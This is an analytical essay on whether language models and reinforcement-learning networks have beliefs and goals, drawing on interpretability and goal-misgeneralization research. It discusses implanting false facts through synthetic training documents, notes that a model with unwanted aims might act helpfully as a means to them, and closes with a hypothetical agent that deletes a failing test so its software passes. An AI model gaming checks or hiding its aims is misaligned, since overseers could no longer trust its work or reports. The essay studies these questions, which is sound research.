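In one experiment, researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped its representation of Spanish for that of French. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The representation of Spanish was present in the model's activity during all these tasks but affected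 the answers in only some of them, so a representation that the model uses for one task may have no effect on another.

A second experiment used line length. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. While the model did this, no numbers appeared among its reportable representations, and swapping numbers there did not change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46", but a swap changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, a similar swap changed the answer from F to S.

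The line count looks subdoxastic in the first task and more like a belief in the other two, where the model could bring the count into its reasoning when a question required it. In Stich's examples, the information stayed in the system that stored it. People cannot, for instance, inspect the rules in their language system by deciding to.

We should be cautious about calling the reportable representations beliefs, because most of what people believe is not in their thoughts at any given moment. Fred believes that the beer is in the fridge even while he is thinking about football. The workspace contains what the network is using now, so any standing beliefs the network has must depend on its connections, which last after it has finished processing a text.

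The other is that the representation of Texas or of a spider is more like a word than a claim, and a word like "Texas" is not true or false. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals a collection of concepts without showing how the model binds them. It could find "John", "loves" and "girl" without showing who loves whom. The model presumably distinguishes these cases somehow, since it can answer questions that depend on the difference, but these experiments do not identify how. They are therefore better evidence of inferential role than of combinatorial structure.

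Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists who developed one version of the workspace theory, welcomed the findings in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They regard global availability as one of two requirements for machine consciousness and think the model has something like it. They also point to important differences from people, including that the model has no body and no lasting memory for events. Their argument is mainly about consciousness; for belief, we only need to know that some of the model's representations are available to many processes. Anthropic's researchers produced this evidence about the company's own models, though the commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on a model with public weights.

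### Implanted facts

If someone came to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, we would expect this to affect how she set her oven and perhaps what she thought about the cost of running a bakery. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a false claim spreads like this in a language model. They used 24 claims, from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity, and usually implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They compared three methods:

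- They told the model the claim in its instructions.
- They edited the connections associated with the fact.
- They generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then gave the model tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. For the claim about cakes, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

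Editing the connections worked poorly, often changing one consequence of the fact and leaving the others as they were. Recruiting C is similar in that it changes only what the rat does with its paw. Instructions and documents both led the network to apply the false claim to related questions, though they worked less well for the most obviously false claims.

The two methods differed when the researchers challenged the model. They either told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often gave it up. Most models trained on documents kept the claim and sometimes argued back, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Making the reasoning model Qwen3-32B think longer before answering had almost no effect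 on six implanted claims.

A claim can therefore spread to related conclusions without being believed. A person can suppose that cakes bake at 450°F, work out what would follow, and then drop the supposition. The models given instructions behaved rather like this, while those trained on documents behaved more like believers.

However, the spread may not show that the models inferred anything. The documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications. A model trained on them might have learned directly how hot bakeries are, just as a crow might learn a second use for its knowledge of the den through a second round of training. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents was an important reason for the spread. This fits direct learning, but it also fits the idea that a network must be trained on a fact in many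 contexts before it can use it in new ones. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test consequences that none of the documents touched on.

Some of the implanted claims were also poorly integrated. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. People can be inconsistent in similar ways, as were the chimpanzees who followed the rule about sweets only when they saw numerals. Still, if the model had a single belief about gravity with a rich inferential role, we would expect it to use that belief in both tasks.

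The researchers also used probes to look for differences between implanted falsehoods and ordinary facts. In a smaller model, probes trained to tell them apart detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier recent events. A detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieved the claim, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

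### Facts that don't reverse or connect

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually answer the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this ability, found that language models could not. Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities like Barrington, paired each with a unique description, and trained models on statements that always put the two in the same order. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that models trained with the name first, when given the description, were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

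This is a serious failure of inferential role, because the stored fact helps the model answer one question but not another that any believer would connect with it. It differs from a lack of systematicity, since a model might represent both "Barrington is the director" and "the director is Barrington" well when it reads them, and still be unable to recall in one direction a fact it learned in the other. People have a milder form of the problem. Someone who knows a poem by heart may find it hard to say which line comes before a given one.

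Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, wrote that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because many facts are rare and appear in only one order. They reduced it by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, and 0 per cent for Llama, which learns only to continue text. A different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The reversal curse therefore results from how certain models learn and is not inevitable in neural networks.

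A second failure is that a model may know two facts separately and still not connect them unless it writes out the steps. Mikita Balesni and colleagues named this the two-hop curse in 2024. In one version of their test, they trained a model on the fact that an invented person works at a certain real bridge, then asked about a property of the bridge where she works.

The curse persists. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used 1,380 such questions and found that ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 0.17. When the researchers named the bridge or other entity directly, accuracy was about 0.66, so without the name models failed on about three quarters of the questions they could otherwise have answered. Only one of the methods tested overcame the problem, by storing a new fact in the form in which the model already reads such entities.

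Models do much better with facts from their original training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions that required two or three steps without letting them write out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of the two-step questions and 18 per cent of the three-step questions. When the model's text also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which carried no information about the answer, these figures rose to 60 and 34 per cent. The same numbers raised Claude Opus 4 from 17 to 31 per cent on two-step questions, but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three-step ones. Gemini's scores may be too low, because its reasoning cannot be switched off and the tester counted any response that included reasoning as incorrect. Given these results, the two-hop curse does not prove that language models cannot chain facts internally.

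*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model correctly retrieved the middle entity but its higher layers often failed to use it. A probe would have found the entity and made the model's reasoning look better than it was.

### Selecting a state for its joint role

These successes and failures bear on Ludwig's doubt that reinforcement could make a state's whole role fit its content. Unlike the simplest kind of reinforcement, backpropagation corrects each connection in a way that depends on what the rest of the network was doing.

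Suppose a state *h* affects the output *y* only together with another state *g*, so that *y* = *g* × *h*. If the correct output is *t*, and the error is ½(*y* − *t*)², then the rate at which the error changes with *h* is

(*y* − *t*) × *g*

Let *h* be 0.5 and *t* be 1. If *g* is 1, the output is 0.5 and the rate is −0.5, so training will tend to raise *h*. If *g* is 0, the error is larger, but the rate is 0, so training does not change *h*. The correction to *h* therefore depends on *g*. If *h* helps to produce many outputs across many texts, the corrections from all of them add up, and training favours a version of *h* that works well across its uses.

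This means a network can benefit from developing an internal state for Texas. Suppose it must answer 20 questions about each of 500 cities, all concerning the US state the city is in. It could learn 10,000 separate answers, or it could learn which of the 50 US states each city is in and 20 facts about each one, which makes 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 facts. The second solution requires learning much less and also gives the right answer for city-question pairs that never occurred in training. An internal state for Texas would help with all 20 questions because it occurs when the city is in Texas, so training could select it for its joint role in answering them *because of what it indicates*. That would extend recruitment in the way Dretske needed.

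The argument shows only that training can do this. Training can also reduce the error without connecting anything. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studied small artificial problems in which a network learns that *a* leads to *b* and that *b* leads to *c*. The network can fit the two facts with separate features. In effect, it may represent *b* one way as an answer and another way as a question, with nothing to make the two agree, and it then fails to get from *a* to *c*. Adding examples in which *b* leads to *b* was enough for the network to get from *a* to *c* reliably, most likely because these examples force it to connect its two representations of *b*.

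So the deciding factor is whether success in training depends on the connection. If a network stores each use of a fact separately, it has many chances to be wrong when the fact appears in many contexts, but hardly any when the fact always appears in the same order in a few similar sentences. This would explain why models can often chain facts from their original training but have trouble doing so with new facts from narrow fine-tuning, although the experiments did not directly compare variety of contexts with repetition as explanations.

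Ludwig's general doubt therefore seems mistaken about neural networks. But his opponents cannot assume that a trained state has a joint role just because training could have given it one, since a single network may contain some states that interact widely and others that do little more than C does.

### Are these states beliefs?

Some critics think we can rule out beliefs in language models without examining their representations. As Herrmann and Levinstein report, Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the network succeeds. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for having descendants, but true beliefs often helped them survive. Similarly, a network might represent the world accurately because this helps it predict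 text.

This reply is right, as the case of Dallas illustrates. The model predicted the next word partly by representing a state that the text never mentioned. But the reply only shows that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representations that meet their standards. In that case, they think it wouldn't be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

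Other critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, doubt that a system that learns only from text can connect its words with the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that language models can refer to things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning depends on the role concepts play inside the system. This dispute is mostly about whether the models' internal states have content. Even if the defenders are right, a state with content may still be subdoxastic rather than a belief.

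Donald Davidson set a much higher standard, because he thought that isolated states that do not cohere with others are not beliefs. The newly implanted facts that models cannot chain seem to fail this standard. The representations of Texas and France do better, since they contribute to many conclusions, but a critic could fairly ask whether the model's claims about gravity, for example, cohere well enough. Davidson's standard applies to the whole system, so we can't use it to count a few well-connected states as beliefs and ignore the rest. Stich's test is more useful here because we can apply it to one state at a time, and by that test some of these representations come much closer to beliefs than C does.

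The standard of use also depends on what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve, which we have not yet settled. As with the man who thinks you have insulted him, we cannot say what a belief should lead the model to do without knowing this. More accurate beliefs should make the model's answers more accurate if it is trying to tell the truth, but should make its lies more effective if it is trying to deceive.

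## Whether trained networks have goals they reason from

The reward that engineers choose for a network can be a misleading guide to what the network is trying to achieve. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The network learned to play well. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

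### A reward the network ignores

While the network was learning, it fitted Dretske's definition of desire. Reaching the coin strengthened whatever had led to it, so the network was receptive to coins and, on his account, had a pure desire for them. It was not equally receptive to reaching the end of the level, because only the coin triggered the reward, even though the two always happened together. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, networks became much more likely to go for it. The original network would presumably have learned to do so too if its training had continued with the coins moved, so it was receptive to coins even though it ran to the right.

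A defender of Dretske could say that the network wanted the coin but was wrong about where it was. A false belief like that would explain why Fred goes to an empty fridge, but not why he walks past a beer he can see on the table. The network may not even be able to have a belief about where the coin is. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used the same training algorithm on CoinRun and found evidence that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

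Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports a remedy: a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. A player that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the difference between the two scores may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

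The network may at least want to reach the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if it is more probable when the agent is assumed to be pursuing some reward than when it is assumed to be following an arbitrary fixed policy. They applied this test to simple paths through a grid. A policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. One that had memorised a single route, and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The test separates competent failures from incompetent ones, but it tests behaviour, much as Dennett would recommend, so a network might pass it by following a rule such as "keep right, and jump if something is in the way", without representing the end of the level as an outcome.

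Two parts of the network also seemed to favour different things. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest with the player just in front of the wall, but the player ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there.

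The critic's estimate is an expected reward, and Pober identified desire with a kind of expected reward. On his view, the system would want to be at the wall, even though it runs straight past it. Pober could reply that an expectation has to help guide what the agent does now, as it presumably does in the monkey that sees the light. The critic affected the actor only during training, so its expectation did not influence the agent's behavior in the test.

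### After training stops

Engineers often stop training a network once it performs well enough, and its connections stay fixed after that. Nothing can strengthen such a network's behaviour, so it is no longer receptive to any reward in Dretske's sense. It therefore has no pure desires, and no derived desires either, since those come from pure ones.

A game-playing network plays the same way the day after its training ends as it did the day before, so it is hard to accept that it lost all its desires overnight. Similarly, a person whose brain injury stopped rewards from changing her habits could still want her lunch, look for it, and be disappointed to find the fridge empty. Dretske could reply that the frozen network acts because of desires it used to have, but when we explain Fred's walk to the kitchen by his beliefs and desires, we cite a drink that he wants now.

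Besides receptivity, Schroeder's theory requires that the learner represent the outcome and that this representation help drive its learning. In CoinRun, the program that runs the game detects the coin and issues the reward. The learner desired coins if that program is part of it, but not otherwise. If the learner did desire them, we have to ask what happened to the desire when training stopped. Pober's comparison of a desire to a switched-off light bulb would fit a network whose training has only paused. But if engineers copy the finished network to another computer without the training program, the copy lacks even an inactive desire.

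Schroeder can therefore explain why the network that runs past the coin does not want it. But he would also have to say that a frozen network does not want coins, even if it had trained with coins in many places and now sought them out wherever they were.

Butlin thinks a frozen network can still be an agent. He starts from a different objection to Dretske's account, that it makes even the image classifier AlexNet an agent. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give a label because of what the label will lead to. A system that learns from reward can learn from such effects, as DQN did when it learned moves in Atari games that brought rewards only later. On Butlin's view, agents are systems whose outputs come from learning that is sensitive in this way to the outputs' consequences. Such a system is still an agent once frozen, because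 its past learning still explains what it does.

This makes agency depend heavily on history. Suppose engineers record every move a reward-trained network makes, then train a second network to copy those moves by giving it the correct one for each situation. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even if the two networks behave identically. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not immediately be an agent. But it is hard to see how two networks with the same structure and activity could differ in whether they *reason from* a goal.

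Butlin distinguishes his notion of a goal from the one psychologists use when they contrast goal-directed action with habit, so a network could have a goal in his sense even if every move it made was a habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a more demanding kind of agency, which he thinks we can reasonably call action for reasons. It belongs to systems that use a model of their environment to search through the outcomes of possible actions.

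### Whether reward becomes the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the common description of reward-trained systems as trying to get as much reward as possible confuses reward's role in training with the trained agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would prefer getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any to eating pizza without getting the reward.

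He argues that reward strengthens the processing that led to it. Suppose that whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, someone presses a button that delivers reward. The reward strengthens the processing that recognised the rubbish and moved it to the bin. If none of this processing concerned the button, the reward has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button. The robot might later find out what the button does and still have no interest in pressing it.

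Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in training, selecting for getting reward also selects for reaching red things. Natural selection likewise favoured our ancestors for having descendants, but people care about many other things. CoinRun fits this argument, because reaching the right-hand end always went along with reward in training.

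According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's essay, the writer Gwern objected that a broad range of learning algorithms do make reward the aim. At least some seem to, such as R-Max, a model-based algorithm Butlin describes. R-Max keeps a table of how much reward to expect in each state. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps, adds up the expected rewards for each sequence of actions, and begins the sequence with the highest total. It therefore represents reward and bases its choices on it. If we changed a number in the table, R-Max could choose differently at once, just as the model-based learner did when pellets became worthless.

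Turner limits his claim to model-free algorithms that adjust the network's choices directly, so R-Max is not a counterexample. He has since conceded that he overlooked language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reward training begins. Such a model may well have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

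Turner's argument is a weaker objection to Dretske than one might expect, because Dretske holds that the rat wants food, not the chemical signal that food produces in its brain. He could likewise say that the robot wants the rubbish in the bin. CoinRun is a harder case for him because the network pursued neither the reward signal nor the coin that triggered it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

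In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the level impossible to finish, so it helps to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for planning. They asked whether it formed plans anyway, whether it evaluated them by their consequences, and whether the plans influenced its moves.

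The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activity: whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the player would later push a box off it, and which way. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had apparently worked out much of this itself. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes an obvious route that would not work appeared first and a longer one replaced it, which suggests that the network was evaluating its options. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

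To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activity by adding the patterns that stood for "never" on squares of the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they did the same with patterns from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route.

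| Layer of the network changed | Player's route, learned patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns had very uneven effects, but the learned ones worked much better in every layer. The plans decoded by the probes also changed, so the network seems to have acted differently because its plan was different.

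The label "model-free" is a poor guide to what this network learned, because it describes only the method of learning. The model-free learner with the lever and the chain stored only a value for each action. The Sokoban network also learned without a model, but it came to represent a push as one step in getting a box to a target. This is much closer to the means-end thought that the rat's state C lacked. The states that make up the plan both predict what the player will do and direct it to do so, which is how Millikan describes human intentions.

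We know less about the network's goals. The interventions changed its route without changing what it was trying to achieve. A test analogous to outcome devaluation would make one kind of target worthless and check whether the network stopped pushing boxes onto it. A frozen network can't learn about the change from experience, and the image of the board doesn't show what a target is worth, so the network would presumably keep pushing boxes onto the worthless targets.

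This failure would not be conclusive, because a person with one aim may also be unable to give it up and still reason very well about how to achieve it. But without any way to change the value of the outcome, it is hard to tell whether the network's planning depends on a separate state that represents filling the targets as worthwhile, or whether the network simply plans routes to targets whenever it is given a board.

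Language models seem to plan ahead too, at least over short stretches. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for words such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line differently. When they inserted features for an unrelated word, the model could write a line ending in that word.

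Here, changing a represented outcome changes the steps that lead to it, which resembles a goal that lasts for one line. However, Butlin argued that looking ahead would not make a language model an agent if it did so only to better predict the next word. The couplet experiment does not settle whether the model chose the earlier words to reach the rhyme or only predicted what a poet with that rhyme in mind would write. The difference may matter little for a single line of verse, since the same represented word shapes the line either way.

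### What achieving many goals requires

Bush and colleagues found plans by looking inside one network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead prove a theorem about any agent that can achieve enough different goals. They assume an environment with the following features:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.
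- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may have up to *n* steps, which the agent has to complete in order, and may include alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and tell her it is broken". The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a number from 0 to 1.

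Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain new state. The theorem states that we can calculate an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.75) if it can handle goals of up to 201 steps.

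The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose an action opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. It must first commit to one of two outcomes, that the door opens more than *k* times or at most *k* times. The chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, and of at most seven about 62 per cent. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. We can infer from where it switches that the door opens about seven times in ten.

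Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. It can choose perfectly even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The main theorem does not cover the rat in Dretske's example either, because the rat has one goal and one trained way of reaching it.

The researchers tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. They could still recover a fairly accurate model, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents that can see only part of their environment.

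A model that we can calculate from an agent's choices is not necessarily one that the agent uses, so the theorem does not prove that every sufficiently versatile agent has beliefs about what its actions lead to. The theorem also applies to an enormous table that lists the best move for every combination of goal and past events. We could recover the probabilities by looking up the table's moves, although the table does no reasoning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows.

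No real network could learn a table that large, so a versatile network probably needs a more compact method, and a model it can plan with is an obvious candidate. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how networks learn, not on the theorem. Because the agent can take any goal as input, it is also unclear whether the goal is its own. Changing the goal will change the agent's behavior, much as devaluing the pellets changes a goal-directed rat's, but the agent may have no preference among the goals it receives.

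### Measuring goals in language models

We usually give a language model its goal in words, so we can ask how hard it tries to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

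In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong. To estimate how well a model could do, the researchers tested it separately on measuring a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Suppose the simulated towers average 17 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16.5. Two blocks chosen at random average 15 centimetres, so the model gained 1.5 centimetres over chance out of a possible 2, and its score is 0.75.

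"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities toward the goal they were given, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task, though they could measure well when that was the whole task. Encouraging instructions helped only somewhat. Later models may well do better.

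A model could score low because it has little motivation or because it is bad at keeping track of several tasks. A high score doesn't show that the model acts on a desire, since a rat that pressed a lever out of habit would also score well as long as the food was still good. Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with another of their metrics, the number of measurements a model takes, because a language model can get stuck repeating itself and so appear persistent.

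*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that nobody gave the models. It tests whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For 100 outcomes, the function has to account for choices between 4,950 pairs with only 100 numbers. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no such function fits. *Utility Engineering* reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and argues that the models are developing value systems rather than parroting opinions.

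A sceptic can accept that a model's choices are coherent and still question whether it has desires. A model that has read what many people say about their preferences could learn to answer as a person with stable values would, without those values affecting anything else it does. Fitting a utility function to an agent also doesn't show that the agent values anything. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign one even to a policy that acts completely at random. We could suppose, for instance, that it is indifferent to everything. Coherent choices would be better evidence of desires if the same preferences also explained how the model acted when nobody was asking about them, and if its actions depended on those preferences together with what it took to be true.

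Behaviour may become a less reliable guide to a system's goals as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with unwanted aims could still act helpfully, because doing so may be a good means to those aims. Belief-desire explanations of people already allow for this, since two people with different desires may do the same thing if their beliefs also differ. This is a good reason to examine a network's representations as well as its behaviour.

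### The network, the character and the agent system

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a real example of a belief-desire explanation when it investigated misbehaving AI agents and attributed a motive to them. To assess such an explanation, we need to know what is supposed to have the desire, and there are at least three candidates.

The network itself is the units and connections that training produced. Butlin denies that a network trained only to predict text has goals, because its predictions in training did not affect the text that came next. Training with rewards can change this. When a model earns reward for a whole answer, its early words affect what it can write later, so it can learn to choose them for their later effects. A desire that belonged to the network itself should show up across the many different roles it can play.

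The second candidate is the character that the network plays. If we ask a language model to write as Lady Macbeth, the character wants Duncan dead, but this gives us no reason to think that the network does. Most of the time, the character is a helpful assistant. Its desires are harder to dismiss as fictional, because an assistant can send emails and delete files, while Lady Macbeth cannot kill anyone outside the play. The case for attributing desires to the assistant depends on whether the network represents what the assistant wants and uses this representation to decide what the assistant does. Researchers could test this as they did when they swapped France for China, by replacing the representation of one aim with another and checking whether the assistant then chooses different means in many situations. If it did, we would have much the same reason to speak of the assistant's desires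 as we have to say that the network's representation of France contributes to its conclusions.

The third is the whole agent system. Developers usually connect a language model to a program that runs it repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and stores notes for it to read later. These notes may include a written plan, which makes some tests easy. For example, an experimenter can tell the system that nobody needs the report it is writing, without mentioning its planned steps, and see whether it drops the steps that served only the report. This test is close to outcome devaluation, and the system can respond to it even though the network has stopped learning.

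A system that keeps notes may be receptive to reward in something like Dretske's sense. Suppose it tries two ways of finding a document and writes down that the second worked. When it later reads the note, it is more likely to use the second way. Success has strengthened the behaviour that led to it, but the change is in a file, not in the network's connections. The file also represents the success, so this kind of learning is perhaps closer to what Schroeder requires than the training in CoinRun was.

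However, a written plan may have no effect on what a model does. The model might write a sensible plan because people expect to see one, then do something else. To tell whether the plan guides its behaviour, we have to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes too, as with the Sokoban player.

These three candidates lead to different predictions. Suppose an agent system has to repair software so that it passes a set of tests, and the system deletes a test that keeps failing. If a line in its notes caused the deletion, removing that line should stop it. If the assistant character wants to look successful, the behaviour should change when the instructions describe a different kind of assistant, even if the notes stay the same. If reward training has left the network with a habit of removing whatever prevents a passing grade, the system may keep deleting tests regardless of the notes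 or instructions.
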